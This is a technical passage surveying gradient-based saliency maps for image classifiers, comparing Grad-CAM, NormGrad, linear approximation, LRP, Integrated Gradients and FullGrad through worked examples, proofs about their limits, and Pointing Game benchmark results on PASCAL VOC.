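Negative values are discarded because their locations probably belong to other classes. In the example, the average gradient is (1, −4/3), so the scores are 5, 0 and 5.

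Grad-CAM's score of 5 at location 3 is misleading. A stronger activation there would lower the class score, so linear approximation gives −5. Grad-CAM replaces the gradient at location 3 with an average dominated by the much larger gradient at location 2. No aggregation rule could produce the score of 5 from location 3's own contribution, because the score depends on gradients at other locations.

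*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) makes this criticism and proposes HiResCAM, which keeps each location's own gradient. Its formula is the same as that of linear approximation at a convolutional layer. Draelos and Carin compared HiResCAM with Grad-CAM on a network that detects abnormalities in chest CT scans. For findings in the lungs, HiResCAM marked the lungs, while Grad-CAM marked the heart and the body wall.

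Averaging the gradient over locations changes nothing when the gradient is already the same at every location, as it is just before global average pooling in a ResNet. A single linear layer computes the class scores from the channel averages. On a 7-by-7 grid, each activation has a weight of 1/49 in its channel's average, so the gradient of a class score at every location is that class's weights divided by 49.

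An older method called CAM multiplies the activations by these weights directly. The factor of 1/49 disappears when software rescales the map, so CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical maps at this point in the network, as Draelos and Carin proved. Grad-CAM does fit the extraction and aggregation scheme here, as a scaling layer whose contributions are summed, with negative results set to zero. Rebuffi and colleagues limit their derivation of Grad-CAM to networks of this kind.

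The same setting reveals how Grad-CAM and NormGrad are related. A dot product equals the product of the two norms times the cosine of the angle between the vectors. If every location has the same gradient g, then

Grad-CAM at u = max(0, cos(g, x_u)) × ‖g‖ × ‖x_u‖

and the last two factors are NormGrad. Rebuffi and colleagues describe Grad-CAM here as NormGrad with a filter that lets through only the locations where the gradient and the activation point in similar directions.

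Without this filter, the pattern in the map doesn't depend on the class. The factor ‖g‖ is the same at every location, so NormGrad varies across the picture only with ‖x_u‖, which comes from the forward pass. Choosing another class makes the whole map brighter or darker, and rescaling removes this difference. Suppose the average gradient in the example, (1, −4/3), applied at every location. All three activations have a norm of 5, so NormGrad would be 8.3 everywhere, and every other class would also produce a uniform map. Multiplying these values by the cosines of 0.6, 0 and 0.6 gives Grad-CAM's 5, 0 and 5.

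The uniform map correctly describes the weight gradient. Training on a different label would use the same activations, and all three locations would still make contributions of equal size. But such a map cannot show why the network chose one class over another. This may be why, in tests by Rebuffi and colleagues, NormGrad located objects best one block before the end of ResNet-50, while linear approximation, selective NormGrad and Grad-CAM did best at the end.

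### Grad-CAM++

Grad-CAM++ is a popular variant that keeps only positive gradients and gives each location its own weight when combining them. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ Is Equivalent to Grad-CAM with Positive Gradients*, show that these weights make little difference in practice. The formula for the weight of location u in channel k simplifies to

1 / (2 + g_k × the sum of channel k's activations over all locations)

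and the second term in the denominator is usually small. For one sample picture on VGG16, most weights fell between about 0.48 and 0.53, and they also clustered around one half across 10,000 pictures. Multiplying everything by one half has no effect after rescaling. What remains is Grad-CAM with negative gradients set to zero before the averaging.

Lerma and Lucas then darkened the parts of each picture that a map rated as unimportant and measured the network's confidence in the correct class. They used 4,219 pictures for which the network had given the correct class a probability above 50% before darkening. With maps based on class scores, confidence was on average 1.24 times as high for Grad-CAM++ as for Grad-CAM, but only 1.06 times as high as for Grad-CAM with positive gradients. With maps based on probabilities, the ratios were 1.27 and 1.01. Most of Grad-CAM++'s improvement over Grad-CAM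 therefore came from dropping the negative gradients.

The elaborate weights can even do harm, because they become enormous when the denominator is close to zero. A few exceeded half a million in magnitude. Lerma and Lucas also found errors in the original derivation, which treats the weights as constants although they depend on the activations.

Their result places Grad-CAM++ approximately within the scheme. Just before global average pooling, the gradient is uniform across locations and the activations are never negative, so dropping the negative gradients is the same as dropping the negative products g_k x_k. At that layer, Grad-CAM with positive gradients and selective NormGrad therefore differ only in that the first sums the remaining products and the second takes their norm.

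### Methods that the scheme leaves out

**Guided backpropagation** changes the backward pass. An ordinary ReLU passes a gradient back wherever its activation was positive. Guided backpropagation also requires the incoming gradient to be positive and otherwise sets it to zero. The result is no longer the derivative of the class score, so multiplying it by the activations doesn't give contributions to any weight gradient.

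**Layer-wise relevance propagation** (LRP) is a family of rules for dividing the class score among the neurons of each layer in turn, down to the pixels. At least one of these rules fits the scheme. Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, studied the z-rule, which divides a neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to each input's value times its weight. These products add up to the neuron's activation, which equals its relevance at the top of the network, so the two cancel and each input receives its own product. The same cancellation happens at every layer below.

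The final result is the input gradient times the input, which is linear approximation applied to the pixels. The proof holds for networks with only ReLUs and max-pooling, and it treats biases as extra inputs. The scheme does not cover another common rule, which passes relevance only through positive contributions. According to Khakzar and colleagues, this rule is equivalent to Excitation Backprop.

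**Integrated Gradients** addresses a problem called saturation. As Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, explain, the gradient can vanish at some input values and then no longer shows how much the input matters. Integrated Gradients therefore starts from a baseline x′, such as a black picture, and averages the gradient over all the blends between the baseline and the real picture. The score of input i is

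(x_i − x′_i) × the average gradient for input i along the way

This combines gradients from many artificial pictures, so it doesn't describe a training step on the real one.

*SmoothGrad* (2017) averages gradient maps over copies of the picture with random noise added. It would fit the scheme with a small extension. Since a training step on a batch also averages gradients, one could treat the noisy copies as a batch and average each location's contributions before aggregating them. The map would then describe training on the noisy copies.

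**FullGrad** comes closest to the scheme, because it uses gradients of the network's real biases. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, begin with a ReLU network that has no biases. Doubling such a network's input doubles its output, and it follows that the output equals the sum of the inputs times their gradients. With biases, the sum needs a second part:

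f(x) = Σ_i x_i × (gradient for input i) + Σ_j b_j × (gradient for bias j)

The bias terms can account for the entire output. For example, the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) outputs 1 at x = 2. The ReLU is inactive there, so the gradient with respect to x is zero, and gradient times input is also zero. The inner bias has a zero gradient too, so the whole output comes from the outer bias. Srinivas and Fleuret also count fixed quantities, such as the running averages in batch normalisation, as biases, and found that these were often much larger than ordinary biases.

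In a convolutional layer, location u's share of the network's output is its contribution to the bias gradient multiplied by the bias. To draw the map, FullGrad takes the absolute values of these terms for every channel in every layer, rescales them to run from 0 to 1, enlarges them to the size of the picture, and adds them to a map of the input times its gradient, processed in the same way. Taking absolute values and rescaling change the terms, so the map no longer sums exactly to the output.

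### Are these maps really about training?

One can derive linear approximation without any mention of training. A first-order Taylor expansion replaces a function near a point with a linear function of the same value and slope. If one uses it to estimate how much the class score would fall when all the activations went to zero, the result is

f(x) − f(0) ≈ Σ_i g_i x_i

Adding up the terms at each location gives linear approximation. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2020) prove this for gradient times input in *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods*, and *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) repeats the result. The 2016 paper by Kindermans and colleagues, which Rebuffi and colleagues cite for linear approximation, also uses Taylor expansions. Wang and colleagues note that the values of the gradient map are the coefficients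 of the same kind of expansion.

The Taylor account also covers methods that the training account leaves out, including Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and maps made by hiding parts of the picture. Guided backpropagation fits neither account. Deng and colleagues explain that it does not analyse a change in the network's output.

The Taylor account also identifies what linear approximation misses. For example, the function f = x_1 × x_2 has a value of 6 at the point (2, 3). The gradient there is (3, 2), so gradient times input gives 6 to each variable. These scores add up to 12, twice the actual value, because a linear function cannot represent the interaction between the variables. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives 3 to each variable, for the correct total of 6.

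Deng and colleagues tested the effect of adding second-order terms on small convolutional networks that recognised handwritten digits. They measured infidelity, which is high when a map poorly predicts how removing parts of the picture changes the output. Adding the terms lowered infidelity from 0.48 to 0.27 in one network and from 0.84 to 0.75 in another. The training account gives no reason to add these terms.

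A more basic reason to treat the training account as optional is that an imagined layer lets us rewrite any derivative with respect to an activation as a contribution to a weight gradient. This equality holds by construction for every network, including an untrained one, so it is not evidence that the gradient map or linear approximation reveals something about learning. No training step changes the imagined weights, and, as the example showed, linear approximation does not predict where a step on those weights would have the greatest effect.

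One argument for this account is that it has led to new maps. NormGrad came from the formula for a convolution's weight gradient, and a Taylor expansion of the class score would not naturally lead to it. At location 2 the first-order terms add up to zero, yet NormGrad gives 25. Once one has the formula, one can explain this number without referring to training. If the activation at a location may change in any direction by up to its own length, then ‖g_u‖ × ‖x_u‖ is the largest possible first-order rise in the score. At location 2, adding (3, −4) to the activation achieves this rise. But this explanation came after Rebuffi and colleagues had found the map through the weight gradient.

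The scheme also helps to explain failures. Grad-CAM applies one average gradient to the whole picture, so its map can distinguish a cat from a dog only if the activations do. Rebuffi and colleagues use this to explain why Grad-CAM fails at early layers. The scheme also shows why NormGrad cannot distinguish classes when it is applied just before global average pooling. Both explanations follow from the formulas alone, though. Draelos and Carin found the problem with averaging by comparing the last layer of a network to a linear regression, without considering training. One could therefore keep the separation of extraction from aggregation, which is the useful part here, and drop the idea that the maps are about training.

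A more recent classification of such methods doesn't involve training. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) classify them by five choices, such as the baseline for comparison and the rule for passing relevance through the network. They argue that every method makes assumptions and that researchers should report these choices along with the map. The five choices don't include the rule for combining channels, which is the only difference between linear approximation and selective NormGrad.

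The training account is strongest for NormGrad at a real convolutional layer, where the weights exist, a training step would change them, and each score is the exact size of one location's contribution to the gradient. A large contribution does not necessarily have a large effect on what the network learns, because contributions can cancel, as those of locations 1 and 3 do.

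## What can be proved about gradient maps

Some properties of a saliency map follow from its formula and the network's structure, so proving them requires no experiment. A proof can show that a map is unaffected by something the output depends on, or changes with something that doesn't affect the output. The proof applies only where its assumptions hold, and several of the best-known results assume random weights, a very deep network or a worst-case model.

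### Adding the same function to every class score

A classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between its class scores. For the picture of a cat beside a dog, scores of 104, 103 and 98 give the same probabilities as 4, 3 and −2. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, use this to change score gradients at will. They add the same function g of the picture to every class score, so that the score for class i becomes

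f_i(x) + g(x)

Suppose the same function g(x) is added to every class score of a network. This multiplies every term in the softmax by e to the power g(x), which cancels, so the new network gives the same probabilities for every picture. However, the gradient of every score now includes the gradient of g. If g is 100 times the brightness of one corner pixel, the gradient map highlights that corner for every class, although the added term has no effect on the classification.

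*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* does this by adding a constant multiple of activations from a network's last pooling layer. The addition doesn't change the loss, so training would not remove it.

Maps computed from the loss avoid the problem because g cancels out of the loss gradient. It also cancels at hidden layers, so NormGrad computed from the loss does not change either. One could also explain the difference between two scores, such as cat minus dog, because g cancels there too.

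Srinivas and Fleuret show that the loss gradient has a weaker version of the same problem. Adding a very small, very fast wave to the loss, such as 0.001 × sin(10,000x) for a pixel x, changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by up to 10. The problem is weaker because the wave changes the loss slightly, whereas the score shift leaves it unchanged, and because the wave must oscillate extremely fast. A limit on how quickly the network's gradient can vary would rule out such a wave.

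The score-shift argument proves that score gradients can be arbitrary, but not that they are arbitrary in the networks people train. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore ask why real gradient maps have any structure. They treat e to the power f_i(x), suitably normalised, as the joint probability density of picture x and class i. Adding g to every score changes how likely each picture is under this density while leaving the class probabilities for a given picture the same. On this view, part of the score gradient describes what pictures look like and is unrelated to telling classes apart.

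They tested this on a ResNet-18 by adding a training term that brings the density closer to that of real pictures. The gradient maps became better at identifying unimportant pixels, but accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. Penalising large gradients also improved the maps and lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points. The experiment supports their hypothesis, but they do not explain why ordinary training would produce a density close to that of real pictures when no term in the loss encourages it.

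### Guided backpropagation and image recovery

Other proofs concern methods that modify the backward pass. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU, gives much sharper maps than the plain gradient. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that in a simple random network these maps approximately reproduce the input image, regardless of the class being explained.

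Their network has one layer of random filters, a ReLU, and a layer of random weights that computes the class scores. The proof considers one patch of the picture at a time:

1. The forward ReLU blocks every filter that responds negatively, so each remaining filter points at least partly in the direction of the patch.
2. The backward ReLU removes filters whose weight for the class score is negative. The map at this patch is therefore a sum of the remaining filters, all with positive weights.
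3. In directions at right angles to the patch, the random filters cancel out. In the patch's own direction they all add up, so with enough filters the sum points along the patch.
4. The overlapping patches combine into the whole picture.

The last step assumes that all patches have the same norm. If the norms differ, the formula divides each patch by its norm, so faint areas appear as strongly as bright ones.

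For the plain gradient, about half the filters have negative weights in step 2. These filters cancel the others, so the map is random noise. In this network, the extra clipping makes the map look good and also removes its dependence on the class.

The number of filters needed grows with the filter's size. For 3-by-3 filters on a colour picture, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand are enough to keep the error below 0.1. A fully connected layer needs far more, because each of its units covers the whole picture. In their tests, a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units reproduced a picture less well than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

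The argument for trained networks is less rigorous. Trained filters in the first layer respond mainly to edges, so the recovered image is missing the patches without edges. To explain why the choice of class still makes little difference, Nie and colleagues infer that two neurons in VGG16's first fully connected layer have almost the same modified gradients because their histograms of weights are very similar. But two neurons can have identical histograms and still have their largest weights on different inputs, so similar histograms don't prove that the gradients are similar.

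*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) extends the result to several other methods. It defines a class of backward rules that increase the dot product between the backward signal and the activations by dropping some terms. The class includes guided backpropagation, the LRP rule that keeps only positive contributions, and RectGrad, which drops gradients below a threshold. In a network with one hidden layer and enough random filters, all of these recover the input. The weights need not be Gaussian, as long as they average zero and favour no direction.

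Zheng and colleagues defend the maps as showing the input information a model uses in its decision, not a score for each pixel. The theorem gives this defense limited support, since a random network's map resembles the whole picture even though the network has learned nothing. Resemblance to the input therefore cannot by itself show which parts a trained network relies on.

### Why some backward rules lose the class

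The LRP rule that keeps only positive contributions has another weakness in deep networks. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, write each layer's backward step as a matrix that multiplies the relevance from the layer above. Under this rule, the matrices have no negative entries. They prove that a long product of such matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, which turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector. Choosing a different class changes only the vector at the top, so after enough layers it can change only the overall strength of the map, which rescaling removes.

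Suppose every layer has two units, and each unit passes two thirds of its relevance to the unit directly below it and one third to the other unit in the lower layer. The explanation of class A starts with all the relevance on the first unit, and the explanation of class B starts with all of it on the second.

| Layers passed | Class A | Class B | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
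| 1 | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.33, 0.67) | 0.800 |
| 2 | (0.56, 0.44) | (0.44, 0.56) | 0.976 |
| 3 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | 0.997 |

Each layer mixes the relevance with positive weights, so its possible directions narrow as it passes through more layers. The columns of the first matrix span a cone, and each further multiplication gives a narrower cone inside the previous one.

The proof requires the matrices to approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles. The second condition matters for convolutional networks. A 1×1 convolution doesn't move relevance between locations, so relevance converges separately at each location, and the class can still affect how much relevance each location has. Larger filters mix neighbouring locations, so the whole map converges, though more slowly than in fully connected layers.

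Real networks have finite depth, so Sixt and colleagues measured how far the convergence goes in VGG16 and ResNet-50. They started the backward pass from pairs of random vectors and compared the results. The cosine similarity reached at least 0.99 for every modified rule they tried except DeepLIFT and the z-rule, which is equivalent to gradient times input in ReLU networks. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative relevance influence each other, and it also converged once they removed this interaction.

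One proposed fix uses the z-rule for the fully connected layers and the positive rule for the rest. In VGG16, changing the class can then make a region of the map brighter or darker, but according to Sixt and colleagues it cannot change which details stand out within the region. They concede that this may be harmless in some applications, such as brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, where local low-level features may be enough for a useful map.

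Neither group's theorem applies to linear approximation, Grad-CAM or NormGrad, because these methods use the ordinary gradient. This is an advantage of restricting the extraction and aggregation scheme to unmodified backpropagation.

### Completeness

Researchers often choose a saliency method by listing properties it should have. The best known is completeness, which requires the scores to add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on a baseline.

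Integrated Gradients has this property because of the fundamental theorem of calculus. As one moves along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, the chain rule gives the output's rate of change as

Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) × (gradient for input i)

Integrating this rate over the whole line gives f(x) − f(x′), and input i's part of the integral is its score.

The proof of completeness for Integrated Gradients needs a gradient at almost every point on the line from the baseline to the input. The original Integrated Gradients paper assumed only that the function has a gradient almost everywhere in the input space, which is not enough. For example, max(x_1, x_2) has no gradient where x_1 = x_2, so there is no gradient to integrate along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Completeness does hold for continuously differentiable functions, and *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*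 (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) also gives a weaker condition for functions of limited steepness.

### Where complete methods do no better than guessing

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that completeness can make a method worse at answering practical questions. For example, suppose two models each take a single feature as input, such as an applicant's income, and their outputs follow straight lines between the values in the table.

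| Feature value | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Model B | 3 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

With a baseline of 0, any complete method gives the feature a score of 5 − 3 = 2 at the value 5 in both models. Raising the feature from 5 increases the output of model A but decreases that of model B, so an applicant who took the positive score as advice to earn more would be wrong about model B. The gradient at 5 distinguishes the two models because it is +1 for A and −1 for B.

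The general proof works the same way. One picks any two kinds of behaviour near the input, then changes each function outside that neighbourhood until both have the same difference in output between the input and the baseline. For several features, the theorem also requires linearity, meaning that if a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score must depend only on its own function. Integrated Gradients meets both requirements, as does SHAP, which averages the effect of adding a feature over all combinations of the others.

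The theorem concerns a user who sees only the score and has to say whether the output rises or falls with the feature. It states that the probabilities of a correct answer for the worst-case rising model and for the worst-case falling model add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves. It assumes that the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood and that the set of possible models includes all the bent functions, which ReLU networks of moderate size can represent.

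The main objection is that this is a worst case, and training may rarely produce such awkward functions. Bilodeau and colleagues respond with an average-case result for models of the form axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution. They state that a complete and linear score at x = 1 has a different sign from the slope in more than a quarter of cases. But their proof leaves out the average of the baseline values, so it works only if this average is zero. With n = 2 and a baseline fixed at 0.9, which their stated conditions allow, the signs differ in only about 1% of cases.

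Their experiments are better evidence that the problem occurs in practice. On five tabular datasets and three image datasets, SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in nearly all tests of whether the output rises with a feature or is sensitive to it at all. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images they were also no better than guessing at predicting the effect of changing one pixel by up to 10% of its range.

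By the definition of a derivative, the gradient accurately approximates the effect of small enough changes to the input, but how small they must be depends on the model. A function can be flat close to the input and then climb steeply, so a gradient of zero does not limit how much the output can change at a distance chosen in advance.

The theorem covers only attribution methods that are complete and linear, so it is narrower than Sarpong and Commey's summary that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. Linear approximation is not complete in general, and NormGrad is neither complete nor linear. Falling outside the theorem does not make a method reliable, however. NormGrad, for example, cannot distinguish a rising output from a falling one, because a norm has no sign.

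Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question first, then running the model on many altered inputs to answer it. In their example, if a model responds to small changes in ten pixels, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect this with over 90% probability, with no false positives. This result assumes a known limit on how steeply the model's output can change, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

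### Retraining and correlated features

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable across retrained models, and complete. Complete here means that the ranking orders every pair of features, not that scores add up.

The proof is four lines long. If two features carry nearly the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies more on the first, and another run may produce one that relies more on the second. A faithful ranking must then reverse the order of the features between runs, which a stable ranking cannot do. Declaring a tie would avoid the contradiction, but the ranking would then be incomplete. The proof was checked with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

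Neighbouring pixels are usually correlated, so one should expect some instability in saliency maps too. The theorem implies that a difference between the maps of two retrained networks is not in itself a fault of the method. A map can still be faithful to the particular network it was computed from.

### Rescaling a channel

The score shift changed the scores but not the probabilities. A stricter test keeps the scores the same too and changes only how the network computes them. Wang and colleagues list the requirement of implementation invariance, which says that two models that compute the same function should receive the same attributions for the same input. Maps of the input pixels based on plain gradients always satisfy it because the gradient depends only on the function, but maps taken from a hidden layer may not.

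In a ReLU network, one can multiply all the weights and the bias that produce channel k by a positive number c. The ReLU passes the factor on, so the activation becomes c times as large. Dividing the next layer's weights for that channel by c then restores every later value. (In a residual network, skip connections add the channel to later blocks, so one has to adjust those blocks as well.) The activation and gradient of channel k become

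x_k → c x_k and g_k → g_k / c

and their product g_k x_k stays the same. Linear approximation and selective NormGrad use only these products, so they do not change at any location. Grad-CAM does not change either, since its average gradient for the channel also shrinks by a factor of c.

In the three-location example, doubling channel 1 turns the activations into (10, 0), (8, 3) and (10, 0), and the gradients into (0.5, 0), (1.5, −4) and (−0.5, 0).

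| Map | Original scores | Scores after doubling channel 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, 4, 1 | 0.5, 4, 0.5 |
| Linear approximation | 5, 0, −5 | 5, 0, −5 |
| Selective NormGrad | 5, 12, 0 | 5, 12, 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 5, 0, 5 | 5, 0, 5 |
| NormGrad | 5, 25, 5 | 5, 36.5, 5 |

NormGrad changes because its matrix g_u x_uᵀ multiplies each channel's gradient by every channel's activation. The diagonal entries are the products g_k x_k, which stay fixed. The off-diagonal entries combine two different channels, and they grow or shrink. At location 2, the matrix changes from [12, 9; −16, −12] to [12, 4.5; −32, −12]. Locations 1 and 3 use only one channel, so they have no off-diagonal entries to change.

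A suitable choice of c can make NormGrad at location 2 arbitrarily large. With c = 10 it is about 161. Its minimum is 24, the sum of the absolute values of the two products, which it reaches at c = 0.75. Rescaling can also change which location ranks first. If location 1 had a score of 30 instead of 5, it would rank first in the original map but second after the doubling, even though the two networks give identical outputs for every picture.

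Whether this is a fault depends on what the map is for. Rebuffi and colleagues propose that a map should describe how a picture would change the weights, and rescaling does alter training. Doubling the channel and halving the next layer's weights for it leaves the network's function unchanged but doubles the gradient of those weights. After a plain gradient step, the change in those weights is twice as large and acts on an activation twice as large, so its effect on the next layer's output is four times what it was. It is therefore reasonable for NormGrad to change under rescaling if it describes a training step, but not if it is meant to explain the function the network computes, because the choice of units is arbitrary.

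A map that passes this test can still depend on other such choices. Where no ReLU separates two linear layers, one can also rotate the channels in the first layer and undo the rotation in the second. At location 2, a suitable rotation turns the activation (4, 3) into (5, 0) and the gradient (3, −4) into (0, −5). NormGrad stays at 25, because rotations preserve lengths, and linear approximation stays at zero. Selective NormGrad falls from 12 to zero, because it depends on how the total divides among the channels. Of the three, only linear approximation stays the same under both changes.

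## Tests against marked objects

None of these proofs predicts where a map's bright areas will fall in a real photograph. The most common way to find out is to compare maps with objects that people have marked.

### The Pointing Game and measures of overlap

In the Pointing Game, Rebuffi and colleagues computed a map for every object class present in each picture. They counted a hit if the map's highest point lay on a marked object of that class or within 15 pixels of one. The score is the percentage of hits for each class, averaged over the classes.

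Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so always pointing at the centre scores 69.6% on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of photographs with boxes drawn around the objects. Researchers therefore also report results for a difficult subset, in which objects of the target class cover less than a quarter of the picture and at least one other class is present. Always pointing at the centre scores 42.4% on this subset.

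A single point reveals nothing about the rest of the map, so other measures use more of it.

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Energy | The share of the map's total that falls inside the marked region |
| Lift | Energy divided by the region's share of the picture, so a uniform map scores 1 |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | After discarding all values below a threshold, the area that the map and the region share, divided by the area that either covers |
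| Relevance rank accuracy | For a region of K pixels, the share of the map's K highest pixels that lie inside it |

These measures can rank the same maps in opposite orders. *SVD-Fusion CAM* tested ten kinds of map on 1,401 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012. Grad-CAM++ had the highest IoU, at 42.8%, and its highest point hit the object 88.2% of the time. The paper's own map had an IoU of only 26.1%, but its highest point hit the object 94.7% of the time. The boxes covered 44% of the photograph on average, so a diffuse map overlapped them more than the paper's compact map did. For objects covering less than a tenth of the photograph, the compact map had the highest IoU as well.

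Ties also affect the scores. The Quantus software library counts a hit if any of the pixels tied for the highest value lies on the object. Methods that score whole patches of a picture, such as LIME, can have hundreds or thousands of tied pixels. When *Playing the network backward* (2026) picked one of them at random, these methods lost most of their advantage. The leading methods' scores also moved closer together when all the maps had the same coarse resolution.

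### The 2020 comparison

Rebuffi and colleagues played the Pointing Game on the 4,952 test pictures of PASCAL VOC 2007. They used VGG16 and ResNet-50, which they had trained on ImageNet and then adapted to the VOC classes. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of hits on all pictures, followed by the percentage on the difficult ones. Contrastive Excitation Backprop, a version of Excitation Backprop designed to separate classes, changes the backward pass.

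| Method | ResNet-50, best layer | ResNet-50, combined layers | VGG16, best layer | VGG16, combined layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop | 90.7 / 82.2 | 88.6 / 82.2 | 82.1 / 67.0 | 78.2 / 65.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 90.3 / 82.3 | 90.5 / 82.6 | 86.6 / 74.0 | 80.6 / 67.8 |
| Linear approximation | 90.2 / 81.9 | 91.2 / 83.8 | 86.4 / 74.5 | 86.9 / 77.4 |
| Selective NormGrad | 87.4 / 77.0 | 88.7 / 79.1 | 86.0 / 72.6 | 86.8 / 74.5 |
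| NormGrad | 84.6 / 72.2 | 83.5 / 70.2 | 81.9 / 64.8 | 81.8 / 64.6 |
| Gradient | 83.9 / 70.3 | 83.3 / 69.4 | 86.6 / 66.4 | 82.7 / 67.4 |
| Centre guess | 69.6 / 42.4 | | 69.6 / 42.4 | |

On ResNet-50, NormGrad, the new method, scored about 6 points below Grad-CAM on all pictures and 10 points below it on the difficult ones. Selective NormGrad closed about half of that gap. Linear approximation, an older method, gave the best results once Rebuffi and colleagues had combined its maps from several layers.

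NormGrad's low score is consistent with its definition. It can highlight both a cat and a dog when the chosen class is "cat", while the Pointing Game counts only the cat as correct. The larger gap on difficult pictures fits this explanation, because these pictures always contain a second class. But they also contain smaller objects, and the comparison does not separate the two effects.

Grad-CAM and linear approximation nearly tied on ResNet-50, which is unsurprising because both did best at the end of the network, where their maps differ only in the negative values. Their scores are also close on VGG16, even though their formulas differ there.

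All the scores are slightly too high, because Rebuffi and colleagues chose each method's best layer from its results on the same pictures. The gradient map is usually computed at the pixels, but on both networks it did better at a later layer. On ResNet-50, it did best at the second of the four main blocks. Rebuffi and colleagues list the earliest layer as the best one for guided backpropagation on VGG16, although they also write that it was never the best for any method.

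### How to combine layers

A map from a deep layer is coarse but depends strongly on the class, while a map from an early layer is detailed but less specific. Combining them might give some of the benefits of both. Rebuffi and colleagues tried four ways of deciding how much each layer should count:

- **Classification accuracy:** they trained a linear classifier on the layer's activations and used its accuracy as the weight.
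- **Feature spread:** they measured how much the layer's average activations varied between pictures of different classes.
- **Linear:** the weight rises in proportion to depth.
- **Uniform:** every layer counts equally.

They then either added the weighted maps or multiplied them, with the weights as exponents. Multiplication favours locations that score fairly well in every layer. With two layers each weighted 0.5, a location with values of 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.5 from addition but 0.3 from multiplication, while a location with 0.5 in both layers gets 0.5 either way.

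For linear approximation on ResNet-50, all eight combinations beat the best single layer, by 0.3 to 1.0 points on all pictures and by 0.7 to 1.8 points on the difficult ones. The published figures of 91.2 and 83.8 use different weightings, the first based on feature spread and the second on classification accuracy. Using one weighting for both would have changed little here, since multiplying the maps with accuracy weights would have given about 91.1 and 83.8.

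The choice of weights mattered more on VGG16, where feature spread lowered linear approximation's score by about 3 points on all pictures and 7 on the difficult ones. Rebuffi and colleagues explain that feature spread depends on the overall size of the activations, which varies between layers for reasons unrelated to class. Accuracy weights improved both linear approximation and selective NormGrad in every test.

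### Why Grad-CAM fails before the last convolutional layer

The linear classifiers also showed that early layers contain less information about the class, since their accuracy rose with depth in both networks. Early filters respond to features that cats and dogs share, such as edges, and only later layers combine these into features specific to one animal.

Grad-CAM can distinguish a cat from a dog only if their activations differ. Suppose an edge channel has an activation of 2 on both a cat and a dog. The gradient of the cat score is 3 at the cat and −1 at the dog. Linear approximation multiplies each activation by its own gradient and gives 6 for the cat and −2 for the dog. Grad-CAM replaces both gradients with their average of 1, so it gives 2 for both.

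On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM did worse than the centre guess for most layers before the last convolutional one. Combining layers also lowered its score on VGG16 from 86.6% to 80.6%, because the combined map included the poor early maps.

### Image grids and equal depth

All these scores assume that the evidence for an object lies on the object. But a network may rightly also use the surroundings, such as the water around a boat, and a faithful map could then count as a miss. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) classes the Pointing Game as a measure of plausibility.

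One way to reduce this problem is to build pictures in which the context of each object is known. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, arranged four photographs in a 2-by-2 grid, each from a different class and each classified by a network with at least 99% confidence. The map for a class should fall in that class's quarter, whether it marks the object or its background. The score is the share of the map's positive values in that quarter, so a uniform map scores 25%.

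Rao and colleagues also compared the methods at the same layers. People usually apply gradient times input at the pixels and Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer, where it explains only a small part of the network. At the pixels, all the gradient-based methods except LRP spread their positive values almost evenly over the grid. At the last layer, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients did about as well as Grad-CAM. The trend was similar in seven networks, which suggests that Grad-CAM's success at locating objects depends heavily on the layer at which people apply it.

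Keeping a separate gradient for each location avoids Grad-CAM's failure, but did not by itself produce good pixel-level maps. Rao and colleagues attributed this to noise and tried blurring the maps. On VGG19, Integrated Gradients with a 257-pixel-wide blur beat Grad-CAM at the last layer, even though Integrated Gradients explained the whole network. The grids were 448 pixels wide, so a blur that wide leaves little fine detail.

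Blurring did not help gradient times input on networks with batch normalisation. Rao and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation shifts activations to both sides of zero and so makes the signs of the products almost random. They tested this on a VGG19 with batch normalisation, and the benefit of blurring disappeared too.

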